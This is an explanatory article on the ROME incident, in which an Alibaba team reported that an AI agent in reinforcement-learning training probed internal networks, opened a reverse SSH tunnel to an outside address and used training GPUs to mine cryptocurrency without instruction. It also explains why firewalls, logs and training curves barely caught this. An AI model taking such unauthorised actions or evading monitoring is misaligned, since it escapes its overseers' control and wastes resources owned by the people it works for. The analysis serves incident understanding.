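# The ROME incident: an Alibaba-linked AI agent, cryptocurrency mining and a reverse SSH tunnel during training

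## The incident in outline and the terms needed to follow it

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba described the ROME incident in a few paragraphs of a long technical report on ROME, its new AI coding model. The team wrote that, during the model's development, an AI agent on its servers had probed internal networks, opened a reverse SSH tunnel (a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside machine that let the outside machine reach back in), and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, the agent had not been instructed to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency. The first alerts came from a firewall, and the researchers thought they were dealing with an ordinary security problem until they compared the times of the alerts with their records of the agent's activity.

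### When it happened and when the world noticed

The team posted its report on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 31 December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The passage drew no wide attention until 6 March 2026, when Alexander Long, the founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, shared a screenshot of it on X and wrote that an "insane sequence of statements" was hidden in an Alibaba technical report. The exact days come from an April blog item, *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission* (2026), which also says Long's post had 1.7 million views. The blog is a weak source for dates, but The Block's news story of 8 March, *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), gives the same month of publication and the same week for Long's post, and also reports the January revision. Axios published *This AI agent freed itself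 and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March, and by 9 March the news had reached general readers through Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026).

The incident drew wide attention in March 2026, when the report was already nine weeks old. The coverage makes this easy to miss. Axios called the paper "new", and the entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated 7 March, the date of the press stories. The events happened before the report, but it is unclear how long before, because the team said the alarm came early one morning but gave no day or month.

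The passage on the incident may have been in the December version of the report, or the team may have added it in the January revision. Neither The Block nor Axios compares the two versions. The difference matters little. If the team added the passage in January, it went unread for somewhat less time, though still more than a month, and the events could have happened as late as January.

In *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, one reader also asked why a paper from around the New Year had reached the mainstream only in March. Another offered what they called the mundane answer, that the incident was an anecdote in the safety section of a capabilities paper from one of the less famous AI companies. Most readers skip such sections, they said, because most are boilerplate.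 This seems to be at least part of the explanation, since the incident takes up little of a document otherwise devoted to training software, data and benchmark scores.

### Agents, training and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program lets it work in steps. The model writes an action, such as a command to run, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. Each action is called a *tool call*.

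An agent might be given a project's files and told to repair a function that counts the days between two dates but gives the wrong answer whenever 29 February falls between them. It might first run a command that lists the files, then open the one that looks relevant, run the project's tests, read the error message, change two lines and run the tests again. The agent chose these steps itself, because the instruction specified only the result. This ability makes agents useful, but it also means that the lack of an instruction to mine cryptocurrency does not by itself rule out mining. The model can in principle issue any command that the surrounding program is able to execute.

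A *rollout* is one complete run of the model on a task. A *trajectory* is the record of that run, including everything the model wrote, every tool call, and every result that came back. Trajectories are used for training, but in this incident they also served as evidence. If a firewall logs a suspicious connection, engineers can look up which rollouts were in progress at that minute and what commands the agent had just issued. The team says this is essentially how it traced the alerts to the agent.

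*Reinforcement learning*, or RL, trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Suppose the model attempts the date task sixteen times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, and in five of them the repaired function passes every test. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the many numbers that determine its output) to make behaviour like that in the five successful attempts more likely, and behaviour like that in the other eleven less likely. It repeats this over many tasks. Nobody shows the model the correct steps, so it has to find them by trying different things. This is why developers want its attempts to vary, and why some of them will be odd.

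An odd action in one rollout is therefore weak evidence about what RL has taught a model, because it may be a chance variation that the next adjustment makes rarer. To say that RL caused a behaviour, and not just that the behaviour happened during RL, one would want to see it become more frequent as training went on, or at least to see that the attempts containing it scored well.

Developers also run rollouts, without such adjustment, to collect examples for training a different model. They have a stronger model, the *teacher*, attempt the date task, keep the trajectories in which it succeeds, and train the other model to imitate them. Both kinds of rollout may run on the same machines, and their logs look much alike, but in this kind the model that acts is not the one in training. A report that something went wrong during a rollout is therefore not enough to identify which model did it.

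All of this happens in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's code can reach. For the date task, the sandbox would hold a fresh copy of the project, the programming language it needs and the tests. The developers would discard the sandbox afterwards, and the original project would be intact even if the agent had deleted every file in the copy.

A sandbox runs on a real server and is isolated from that server only as far as its settings make it. It often needs some network access, for instance to download a software library the project depends on. Other traffic may be able to use the same route out unless someone has blocked it. The team wrote that the behaviour fell outside "the bounds of the intended sandbox". "Intended" refers to the limits the developers had in mind, which may differ from the limits that were enforced. An agent can therefore cross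 the intended limits without breaking through any technical barrier.

### Mining, firewalls and tunnels

Many cryptocurrencies have no central office that records payments. Instead, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared ledger, and the winner receives newly issued coins. This process, called *cryptomining*, uses processor time and electricity to make money. Each computer combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a mathematical function whose output looks random. If the output falls below a set threshold, the computer wins. If not, it tries another number. No known method beats guessing, so a miner's expected share of the rewards equals its share of all the guesses made.

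Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they perform many simple calculations at once. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* points out that such mining relies on this parallel processing. The same property makes GPUs the standard hardware for training AI models. A cluster of training servers is therefore a good place to mine, particularly for someone who does not pay for it, but every hour a GPU spends mining is lost to training.

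Mining also requires a network connection, because a miner has to learn what the current block is and submit a winning guess before anyone else does. A program that runs the same calculations offline uses the processors but earns nothing. Most miners join a *pool*, because a small miner working alone would rarely win. On a network that adds a block every ten minutes, as Bitcoin does, a machine making one ten-millionth of all guesses would win on average once every 100 million minutes, or about 190 years. A pool combines the guesses of thousands of machines and divides the proceeds according to the work each has done, which gives small miners a small but steady income. Pool members have to exchange messages with the pool's server regularly, and security software can learn to recognise these messages.

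Security teams know this traffic well, because thieves have mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for more than a decade. This is called cryptojacking, and the culprits have included insiders as well as hackers. In 2014 Harvard cut off a member of the university from its research computers for running a mining operation on a research network. Bitcoin is now mined on specialised chips, and cryptojackers usually mine currencies that hide their transaction histories, such as Monero. Given this history, it was natural for the Alibaba team to suspect a misconfigured network or an intruder first. The team did not name the currency or give a sum.

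The remaining term to explain is the reverse SSH tunnel. Network engineers call traffic that enters a network *ingress* and traffic that leaves it *egress*. A firewall at the network's boundary allows or blocks connections according to rules. These are commonly stricter for ingress, because a training server rarely needs to accept connections from unknown computers but regularly needs to fetch software and data from elsewhere.

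SSH, short for Secure Shell, is the standard encrypted way to log in to another computer and give it commands. Normally an engineer's computer, outside the firewall, starts the connection. The firewall treats this as incoming traffic, or ingress, and blocks it unless a rule permits it.

In a *reverse SSH tunnel*, the machine inside the network starts the connection, so the firewall treats it as outbound traffic and may let it through. Once open, the connection carries data both ways, and the two machines can be set up to pass requests from the outside machine back along it into the network. The outside machine can then reach something it could never have contacted directly, and the firewall's rule against inbound connections, though still in force, no longer protects anything on that path. The Block accurately described the effect as bypassing inbound firewall protections. Axios called it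 a hidden backdoor, which is a fair description of the effect, but administrators routinely use the technique to maintain machines behind firewalls they do not control.

A tunnel is only a path between computers, so its existence does not show that the model copied itself to another one. Showing that would require separate evidence of what passed through the tunnel. The tunnel also does not show who stood to gain. An agent that already runs commands on a server has little need for a way into that server, and whoever controls the outside machine benefits most directly.

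### What the evidence has to answer

Probing a network, opening a tunnel and mining cryptocurrency are separate acts, which may not have happened together or be equally well evidenced. It also matters whether the agent succeeded or only tried. Semafor wrote that the agent attempted to start mining, whereas The Block wrote in its headline that it hijacked GPUs. The team describes firewall alerts and model logs but reproduces none of them, so outsiders have to judge from the description.

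It is also unclear which model acted, and on what task. Nearly all the coverage names ROME, but one participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed that the passage appears in the part of the report about preparing data, before the part about training, and wondered whether a teacher model had acted instead. Another quoted a post on X, which they took to be a follow-up from Alibaba, about a model that strayed from its task during a security audit. The task greatly affects how strange the behaviour looks. Mining software has no innocent reason to appear while a model is repairing a date function, but it might have one in an exercise about suspicious processes on a server.

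The last question is why the incident happened, and here the published evidence is thinnest. Not everyone agrees that the agent's own choices were the cause. A commenter on a LessWrong post by sfv suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package, and that an outside attacker would have had far more use for the tunnel than the agent did. The team called the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL. Some readers have taken this phrase to mean that the agent wanted money to help it finish its task, and others that the actions were an unplanned by-product of training.

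## How ROME was trained and what its training rewarded

To judge whether reinforcement learning led an agent to mine cryptocurrency, we need to know what the training rewarded. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that contains the passage on the incident, describes the model, the training software, the data and the formula that turned test results into changes in the model's parameters. It omits a few numbers, some of which determine whether the training would have encouraged or discouraged an off-task action, and how strongly.

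### The model

ROME, short for "ROME is Obviously an Agentic ModEl", has 30 billion parameters and builds on Qwen3-MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design from Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Each layer of such a network contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for every token (a word or a piece of one). Only about 3 billion of ROME's parameters are used for each token, so the model needs far less computation than its full size suggests. This helps in RL, where generating attempts takes most of the time. Wang and colleagues do not name the exact version of Qwen3 they started from. The closest match in size is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, for which Qwen lists 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, and 128 experts, of which the router uses eight at a time.

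### One task's path through the system

The team trained ROME with the Agentic Learning Ecosystem (ALE), which consists of three programs. ROLL runs the training, ROCK manages the sandboxes, and iFlow CLI is the agent framework around the model.

Wang and colleagues package a task such as fixing the faulty date function, which miscounts the days around 29 February, as an *instance*. An instance contains a written request, the project's files, a recipe for building the software environment the code needs, and a set of unit tests. A unit test is a small program that checks one thing, for example that the function counts two days from 28 February to 1 March 2024.

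Work on the instance begins when ROLL requests an environment from ROCK. ROCK picks a machine, starts a sandbox there from a stored image and applies network access rules specific to that sandbox. iFlow CLI then assembles the *context*, meaning everything the model reads before it acts. This includes standing instructions, a list of tools, the task and, from the second step on, the history of commands and results. A proxy in ROCK passes the context to the GPUs where ROLL runs the model. The model replies with a command, which runs in the sandbox. iFlow CLI adds the output to the context, and the next step begins.

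This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit. The unit tests then run on the project as the agent left it. ROLL turns their result into a reward, uses it to adjust the model's parameters, and periodically copies the new parameters to the GPUs that generate attempts. Outside training, the same proxy can forward iFlow CLI's requests to another company's model, such as GPT or Gemini. The team chose this design so that an agent in training would receive the same kind of context as an agent in the finished product.

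Real runs can be long, with *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reporting 30 to 50 steps for tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. *RollArt* describes a related Alibaba training system and shares several authors with the ROME paper.

In this design, the model runs in one place and the programs it starts run in a sandbox elsewhere, where they can use a GPU only if the sandbox can reach one. In the system that Gao and colleagues describe, sandboxes run on clusters of ordinary processors, separate from the GPUs. An agent there could easily start a miner, but the miner would have no GPU to use. Wang and colleagues write that the mining diverted GPU capacity from training, so ROME's set-up must have differed in some way. Perhaps the sandboxes shared machines with the GPUs, or some had GPUs of their own, as machine-learning tasks may require. The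 agent may also have got from its sandbox to a machine with GPUs, which would be a much more serious breach. The published description of ALE does not make clear which of these happened.

### How rollouts and training share the GPUs

Both halves of RL, generating attempts (rollout) and adjusting the parameters, need GPUs. Wang and colleagues put rollout at roughly 70 percent of the total cost. Gao and colleagues measured a similar share with a smaller Qwen3 model on 32 GPUs. One round of training on SWE-bench tasks took 366 seconds on average, with 54 percent of that time spent generating text, 15 percent starting the sandboxes and 23 percent updating the parameters.

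In the simplest arrangement, which *CTRL* (2026) calls synchronous time-sharing, all the GPUs generate attempts, then all of them train. This wastes a lot of GPU time, because training cannot begin until the slowest attempt has ended. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on ROLL, cites a finding that the longest responses can be more than twenty times the median length. When that happens, most GPUs sit idle while a few finish.

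ROLL can instead generate trajectories and train the model in parallel on separate GPUs. Finished trajectories go into a buffer, and the training software takes a batch whenever enough have accumulated. By then the model has usually been updated, so it is trained on attempts by a slightly older version of itself. ROLL limits how many versions old a trajectory can be and discards any that exceed the limit. Lu and colleagues measured agentic training up to 2.72 times as fast as synchronous training on the same number of GPUs, and found that the resulting models could perform about as well.

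Wang and colleagues describe a further refinement that moves GPUs between the two groups. As an illustration, suppose the pool has 64 GPUs. At first, all 64 generate attempts. Once the buffer holds enough for an update, ROLL moves the unfinished attempts onto 40 GPUs and assigns the other 24 to training. When the update is done, the 24 go back to generating. The same GPU may therefore run the agent's model and, a few minutes later, train it, so a mining program occupying that GPU would slow down both.

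This way of working also complicates the investigation that followed the firewall alerts. The agent acting at a given moment may be a few versions behind the model in training, and Gao and colleagues write that one training step runs hundreds to thousands of environments at once. The time of an alert therefore only narrows the search to many simultaneous runs, and investigators need the logs of individual commands to find the one responsible.

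### From imitation to trial and error

ROME learned most of what it knew about acting as an agent by imitation, before RL, which came last. The team began with *continued pre-training*, in which an already trained language model keeps learning to predict the next token, here in material chosen for the purpose. The first part used about 500 billion tokens, mainly software tasks built from public code. At 32 million tokens per update, that is about 15,600 updates. To build the tasks, the team collected about a million repositories from GitHub, paired bug reports with the changes that fixed them, and made exercises in finding the faulty file, repairing it and writing tests.

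The second part used about 300 billion tokens of trajectories. Teacher models, including Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B and Anthropic's Claude, had produced them by working in simulated file systems, web shops and similar environments. The material included successful runs and also failures with their corrections, so that the model would learn to recover from mistakes. (These teacher rollouts are one reason why some readers doubt that ROME was the agent in the incident.)

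The next stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, which is also imitation but uses fewer and better examples. Stronger models produced all of the roughly one million examples, of which 70 percent were agent tasks, 15 percent reasoning problems and 15 percent general instructions. The team found that a fair number of the expert demonstrations passed their tests but contained logical errors, and it tried to filter these out along with repetitive tool calls and long-winded reasoning. A second round of fine-tuning used a smaller selection of trajectories that had passed tests, satisfied senior engineers or ranked best among attempts at the same task.

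Fine-tuning also skipped parts of the trajectories it used. The model learned only from steps that had run without an error and seemed relevant to the current subtask, and software masked the rest. The software judged relevance by rules of thumb, such as whether a step was close to a tool call, to drop stale or repeated context. These rules seem unlikely to reliably exclude an unrelated command that ran without an error. Other checks were more likely to catch one. An automatic analysis compared the teachers' behaviour with the intent of the task, and human experts reviewed a sample of trajectories for safety as well as quality. If a teacher did something odd in a run that passed its tests, ROME could have learned to copy it, but only if these checks missed it.

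The RL stage was comparatively narrow, using about 2,000 tasks that the team selected from about 60,000 candidates. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, a second-hand summary of a blog post by the team, two of the selection criteria were that the reference solution passed all the tests and that the tests failed if the agent did nothing. The summary also reports that about 40 percent of early synthetic tasks had incomplete or incorrect tests. Such errors matter more in RL than in imitation learning because in RL the model learns almost entirely from test results.

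### How the method assigns credit

The team's RL method is called Interaction-Perceptive Agentic Policy Optimization, or IPA. It extends REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest RL algorithms, which changes the parameters after each attempt in proportion to

R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ).

Here τ is the trajectory, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model assigns to producing it. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction to move the parameters to make this trajectory more probable. A reward of 1 moves them in that direction, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

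The formula treats the trajectory as a unit, so if an agent takes forty steps and passes, all forty become more likely, including the ones that contributed nothing. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is worse for agents than for models that answer a question in one go. He, Wang and Li (2026), three members of the ROLL team, describe the rewards in agentic RL as sparse and delayed, because the agent makes many decisions before it learns whether any of them was good. According to *A Practitioner’s Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), others who train agents in interactive environments also give a reward only at the end, not for individual turns.

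IPA's answer is to divide the trajectory into *chunks* and give later chunks more credit. A chunk runs from one tool call to the next, so it includes the model's reasoning, the command it writes and the moment the command runs. The credit for chunk k is

G = γ^Δ × R.

R is the reward for the whole run, which is positive only if every unit test passes. Δ is the distance in chunks between chunk k and a reference chunk, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. Wang and colleagues do not specify the reference chunk, but they seem to mean the last one, since they write that chunks close to success get nearly full weight. All the tokens in a chunk share the same G.

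Discounting token by token would not work because a trajectory contains thousands of tokens. With γ at 0.99, a token 5,000 places before the end would get a weight of about 10⁻²², which is effectively zero. A trajectory has few enough chunks that discounting by chunk keeps the weights usable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent repairs the date function in ten chunks, γ is 0.9 and a passing run earns a reward of 1. In chunk 4, the agent starts an unrelated program in the background, then goes back to the bug.

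| Chunk | Action | Credit if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | 0.39 |
| 2 | Opens the date module | 0.43 |
| 3 | Runs the tests and sees a failure | 0.48 |
| 4 | Starts an unrelated program | 0.53 |
| 5 | Searches for the leap-year rule | 0.59 |
| 6 | Edits one line | 0.66 |
| 7 | Runs a single test | 0.73 |
| 8 | Edits another line | 0.81 |
| 9 | Runs all the tests | 0.90 |
| 10 | Declares the task finished | 1.00 |

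Chunk 4 is six chunks from the end, so its credit is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The update makes the unrelated action more likely in similar circumstances, roughly half as strongly as it reinforces the final step. The unrelated action gets more credit than opening the file with the bug, only because it came later.

But the model learns from many runs. Suppose that after chunk 3 the agent sometimes takes this detour and sometimes goes straight to searching for the leap-year rule, and that it passes equally often either way. Without the detour, the run is nine chunks long. The search is then the fourth chunk, five from the end, and its credit is 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the detour. The two actions compete for probability at the same point, so the one with more credit tends to gain probability from the other, and over many runs the detour should slowly become rarer.

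In effect, the discount slightly penalizes wasted steps. Wang and colleagues note as a benefit that the method tends to compress trajectories. The penalty is the same whether the wasted step opens the wrong file or starts a cryptocurrency miner. With γ at 0.99 it almost disappears, since the two credits become 0.95 and 0.94. For training to favor the detour in the example with γ at 0.9, the detour would have to raise the chance of passing by more than a ninth, say from 50 percent to 56 percent. Probing a network might conceivably do that if it turned up a software package the task needed, but it is hard to see how mining could.

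The credit also depends on the length of the run. In a run of forty chunks, a more typical length for SWE-bench, chunk 4 would get a credit of about 0.02 with γ at 0.9, but 0.70 with γ at 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not give the value of γ, so an early off-task action in a long successful run may have received almost no reinforcement or quite a lot.

### Failing runs

Now suppose the same ten chunks end with one test still failing. Wang and colleagues write that the reward is positive only for a full pass, but they do not give the reward for a failure. If it is zero, every chunk gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the run. If it is −1, chunk 4 gets a credit of −0.53, and both it and the sensible steps around it become less likely. A negative reward seems more likely, because the update formula has a separate term for unsuccessful runs, which would have no effect if they all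 scored zero.

Lu and colleagues, describing the family of methods that IPA builds on, note that R can also stand for an *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. Suppose five of sixteen attempts at the date task pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.31. In the simplest version of the calculation, a passing run then counts as +0.69 and a failing one as −0.31. The off-task action in chunk 4 gets +0.37 if the run passes and −0.17 if it fails.

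IPA also handles failures more cautiously than successes. If the current model is less likely to produce a chunk of a failing run than the older version that generated it, IPA reduces the push against that chunk in proportion. For example, if the current model is 0.6 times as likely to produce the chunk, the −0.53 becomes −0.32. This ratio is capped at 1, so the correction never strengthens the push, and it does not apply to passing runs. The correction is meant to keep training stable, because large numbers of failures can otherwise drive a model into producing useless text. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the team at first trained only on successful runs and added failures later. During that first phase, an off-task action could be reinforced if the run passed, but was not directly penalized if it failed.

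The team discarded trajectories spoiled by a network fault, an inconsistent tool response or repeated invalid tool calls. It gave them no penalty and started a new attempt from the same point.

An agent that starts a hard task from the beginning may never succeed and so never earn a reward. Wang and colleagues found that success on such tasks often depends on a few decisions, which they call crucial forks. They therefore started some attempts partway through an expert's successful trajectory. For example, ROME might receive the first six chunks of a solution and write only the last four. The training then combined imitation of the expert's chunks with RL on ROME's own. In these runs, the expert chose the opening actions, even though they appear in the same trajectory as ROME's.

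### What the reward left out

The published reward depends only on whether the agent solved the task. The unit tests check the project, so a test of a date function, for example, gives the same result whether or not a miner is running in the background. The reward does not account for outgoing connections, electricity or GPU time. Training may make an off-task action less likely if it occurred in a failing run, but only because the run failed the tests.

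The team may have used other reward terms that it did not describe. Wang and colleagues say their credit formula is compatible with additional rewards, and Baobao Algorithm Notes mentions penalties for getting stuck in retry loops and other light rewards for good behaviour. Neither describes a penalty for using the network or taking computing power. In response to the incident, the team built training examples with hidden security traps and sample solutions that avoid them. FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, the model's public download page, advertises tests against unauthorised access and unsafe tool use. The released ROME may therefore have had training that the agent in the incident lacked.

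On this evidence, RL better explains why a stray action might persist than how it arose. The reward did not encourage mining and only weakly discouraged it. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the behaviour occurred in passing versus failing runs, so readers cannot directly check whether RL made it more common.

### How capable ROME was

In late 2025 ROME solved 57.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench bug reports, and 24.7 percent (about 22) of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent carries out by typing commands. Both percentages are averages over three runs. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a sister model of the same size, scored 46.3 and 13.5 percent, so the training made a large difference. Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of ROME's teachers, still scored higher, at 65.2 and 27.0 percent.

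These results were strong for a small model but well below those of the best models at the time. Opening a reverse SSH tunnel takes a single command, and mining software is free to download, so neither of the acts that made the incident famous required a more capable model. By the end of 2026, the strongest models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

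## The researchers' account of the alerts, the tunnel and the mining

Nearly all first-hand information about the incident comes from section 3.1.4 of the technical report, "Safety-Aligned Data Composition". The team describes the incident there in two paragraphs and cites it as the reason for adding safety examples to its training data.

### From the firewall to the agent's logs

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. The cloud provider runs this firewall as a service, so the alarm came from outside the training software. The researchers call the alerts severe and varied, with violations including attempts to "probe or access internal-network resources" and traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity". These descriptions don't establish that any attempt succeeded or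 that the traffic came from mining.

The team first suspected misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. The security company Trend Micro had already described such intruders on Alibaba Cloud, criminal groups that wrote malware specifically for its servers. The malware removed the security software that Alibaba preinstalls and then installed XMRig, a widely used mining program.

But the violations kept coming back, at irregular times and "across multiple runs". This counts somewhat against a wrong setting, which would tend to affect the same connections every time, and against malware that restarts on a fixed schedule. It is weak evidence against a human intruder, who could also act at irregular times. It is unclear whether "runs" means single attempts at a task or whole training jobs lasting days.

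The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their system telemetry, which tracks machine activity, and the RL traces, which record what the agent did in each episode (one attempt at a task). They found that the suspicious outgoing traffic "consistently coincided with specific episodes" in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they saw the agent "proactively initiating" the commands behind the traffic. They add that the task prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and that the agent did not need to do it to finish its tasks within the intended sandbox.

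Afterwards the team gathered the logs from its entire dataset and used statistical analysis to sort the unsafe behaviour into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It gives no counts. Under trustworthiness, the team lists concealing side objectives and manipulating logs as things an agent should not do, but the researchers do not report that the agent in the incident hid anything.

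### What the team claims about each act

The team writes that the agent "established and used a reverse SSH tunnel" from an Alibaba Cloud server to an external address. It calls this the most striking instance and describes only one tunnel. The word "used" suggests that the agent did more than open the tunnel, but the researchers do not describe what passed through it or who controlled the other end. They explain that such a tunnel "can effectively neutralize ingress filtering" and weaken supervision. This is true of reverse tunnels in general, but it does not mean that anyone came in through this one.

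A reverse SSH tunnel also needs a machine at the far end that accepts the login. Some public services accept such connections from anyone, and developers use them to show a colleague a web page running on their own computer. Connecting to one of these services would breach the sandbox's intended limits, but it would be a fairly ordinary thing for a coding agent to try. A tunnel to a private server would be more alarming, because somebody would have had to set up that server and the agent would have needed a password or key for it.

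The researchers first describe the alerts as showing traffic "consistent with" mining, but a paragraph later they state without qualification that they observed "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining". A firewall cannot detect what a GPU is calculating, so they must have relied on other evidence, perhaps a list of running programs or the commands in the model's logs, but they do not specify which. They write that the mining "quietly" diverted computing power from training, raised costs and created legal and reputational exposure. "Quietly" need not mean that the agent concealed the mining, since mining software running in the background is unobtrusive anyway.

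Alibaba Cloud's rules for ordinary customers illustrate the legal exposure from mining. Under its *Help and FAQ for handling security violations*, mining is a violation for which the company can shut down a server. Customers can lift the first shutdown themselves, but not a second one if mining resumes.

In the passage, the researchers do not place the tunnel and the mining in the same episode or suggest that one served the other. A miner can reach its pool over a normal outgoing connection, so it does not need a reverse tunnel. The researchers also say nothing more about the probing of the internal network, and they do not claim that the agent gained access to anything there.

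The researchers wrote only that no prompt requesting tunnelling or mining had triggered the events. If "prompt" means the task prompt, as it does earlier in the passage, that leaves open whether something the agent read while it worked triggered them. *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, a news story from the German technology site heise, goes further and says the researchers ruled out prompt injection and any other manipulation. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a project file, and the agent treats it as an instruction.

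### How a firewall recognises mining

Alibaba Cloud's manuals describe what this type of alert is based on. The team does not give its firewall's settings, and some of the manuals date from after the incident, so the manuals indicate what the product can do but not how it was set up that morning.

Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for defending against mining programs* lists three signs of mining: a connection to the address of a known mining pool, a download of known mining malware, and the use of a common mining protocol. The address check is the simplest. The firewall compares each packet's destination address, which is readable even if the contents are encrypted, with a list. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Protection policy*, the firewall also checks domain names and web addresses, and the lists cover more than twenty kinds of threat. A miner can evade the address check by connecting through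 a server that is not yet on the list.

The protocol check can still catch mining traffic because a mining program and its pool exchange short messages in a standard format. The firewall inspects the contents of packets, so it can recognise these messages whatever their destination. Encryption hides them, although Alibaba Cloud's *introduction of intrusion protection principle* describes an option to decrypt outgoing traffic that uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. SSH uses a different kind of encryption. If the mining messages had travelled inside an SSH tunnel, the firewall would have detected only an SSH connection, so the traffic it flagged as mining probably went out by another route.

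Unusual traffic volumes and destinations can also reveal a program. Alibaba Cloud's *View traffic data for assets that access the internet* describes reports of how much data each server sends, where the data goes, and what share of the protocols the firewall could not identify. The firewall can also use past traffic to establish what is normal. Mining sends little data, so volume alone would rarely expose it. A new destination may stand out more, because a server's outgoing connections are usually predictable. A training server might contact only a few software libraries and storage services.

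The tunnel would have been harder to recognise. The firewall has an alert for a reverse shell, a related technique in which a machine inside the network connects to one outside and takes commands from it. But according to Alibaba Cloud, this alert works only if the outside address is already known for receiving such connections. An SSH connection to an unlisted address could look like an engineer logging in to another server. The researchers do not say that the firewall flagged the tunnel, and they may have found it only when they read the logs.

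A firewall alert does not show that a connection succeeded. In monitor mode, the firewall reports suspicious traffic but lets it through. In block mode, it can stop the traffic, though some rules still only report it. Most mining programs wait for a job from the pool before they start calculating, so if the team is right that GPUs were mining, at least some of the connections probably got through.

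None of this would have appeared in the training curves that engineers watch during RL, which plot figures such as the average reward, the share of tasks solved and the size of the parameter updates. Suppose one training step uses 1,000 episodes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a miner runs during two of them. If both still pass their tests, the average reward is unchanged. If the miner makes both fail, the average drops by 0.002, which nobody would notice among the normal ups and downs. Mining might slow a step down, but step times already vary a lot because some attempts take far longer than others.

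Even the usual warning signs on the machine itself are less useful here. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ about detection and response* lists processor use that stays at 80 percent or more and an unknown program that keeps sending data. But heavy processor use is normal on a training server, and a server that runs code for thousands of tasks will have many unfamiliar programs.

### What the matching times can prove

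The firewall alone could not have identified the agent. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Log field descriptions*, each entry records a connection's start and end times to the second, the addresses and ports at both ends, the amount of data, a label such as "Mining Behavior", and the action taken. It has no field for the program, user or sandbox responsible. If many servers share one public address, as they often do, even the server can be hard to identify. Alibaba Cloud offers a tool that traces the private address behind the shared one, with a delay of about 20 minutes. The researchers had to use their own records to trace a connection from a server to an episode.

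Repeated matches in time between alerts and an agent's commands can be strong evidence against coincidence. For example, a server might produce six separate bursts of alerts over two weeks, while the agent on it sometimes runs commands that open outside connections. If the ten seconds after each such command add up to 5 percent of the two weeks, a burst unrelated to the agent would have a 1 in 20 chance of starting within one of those ten-second periods. The chance that all six would do so is 1 in 20⁶, or 1 in 64 million. Coincidence would remain very unlikely even if the investigators had tried a thousand types of command before finding one that fitted.

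The result depends heavily on how narrowly a match is defined. If a match required only that some episode was running code on the server at the time, and this was true for 90 percent of the two weeks, all six bursts would match by chance 53 percent of the time. In a system that runs hundreds or thousands of environments at once, some episode is nearly always running code. Repeated alerts from one program also count only once, since a miner that contacts its pool every minute can produce hundreds of them. The team gives neither the number of separate matches nor the time allowed between command and alert, but its phrase "specific episodes" suggests that it used a narrower test than whether an agent was running.

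If the match was narrow, an intruder acting independently of the agent is very unlikely. The match is much weaker evidence against malicious code that ran inside the episodes. Suppose the agent, while repairing the date function from earlier, installs a calendar library from a public collection, and a criminal has hidden a miner in the library's installation script. The miner starts two seconds after every installation. All six bursts would then match, and they would be irregular because only a few tasks need that library. The timing is equally likely whether the script started the mining or the agent decided to mine.

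An infected Docker image, the stored environment from which a sandbox starts, would have a similar effect. The suspicious traffic would appear in exactly those episodes that used an infected image. Alibaba Cloud warns in its advice on mining that infections can spread widely when an organisation's images already contain a miner.

Malicious code is a serious possibility because ordinary malware often commits the same mixture of violations. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), a blog analysis that is a weaker source because an AI model wrote it, describes a program that scans the local network, opens tunnels and removes rival miners. The backdoor that protects this program can also plant mining software on servers that run AI models. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents investigate break-ins, includes a scenario in which an attacker opens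 a reverse shell and installs a disguised miner. Criminals have also begun to use add-ons for AI agents. Chang's *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, a Chinese cybersecurity agency, that malicious add-ons could trick people into running mining software. That warning concerned users and came months after the incident, but the same approach could work on an agent that installs software without checking it.

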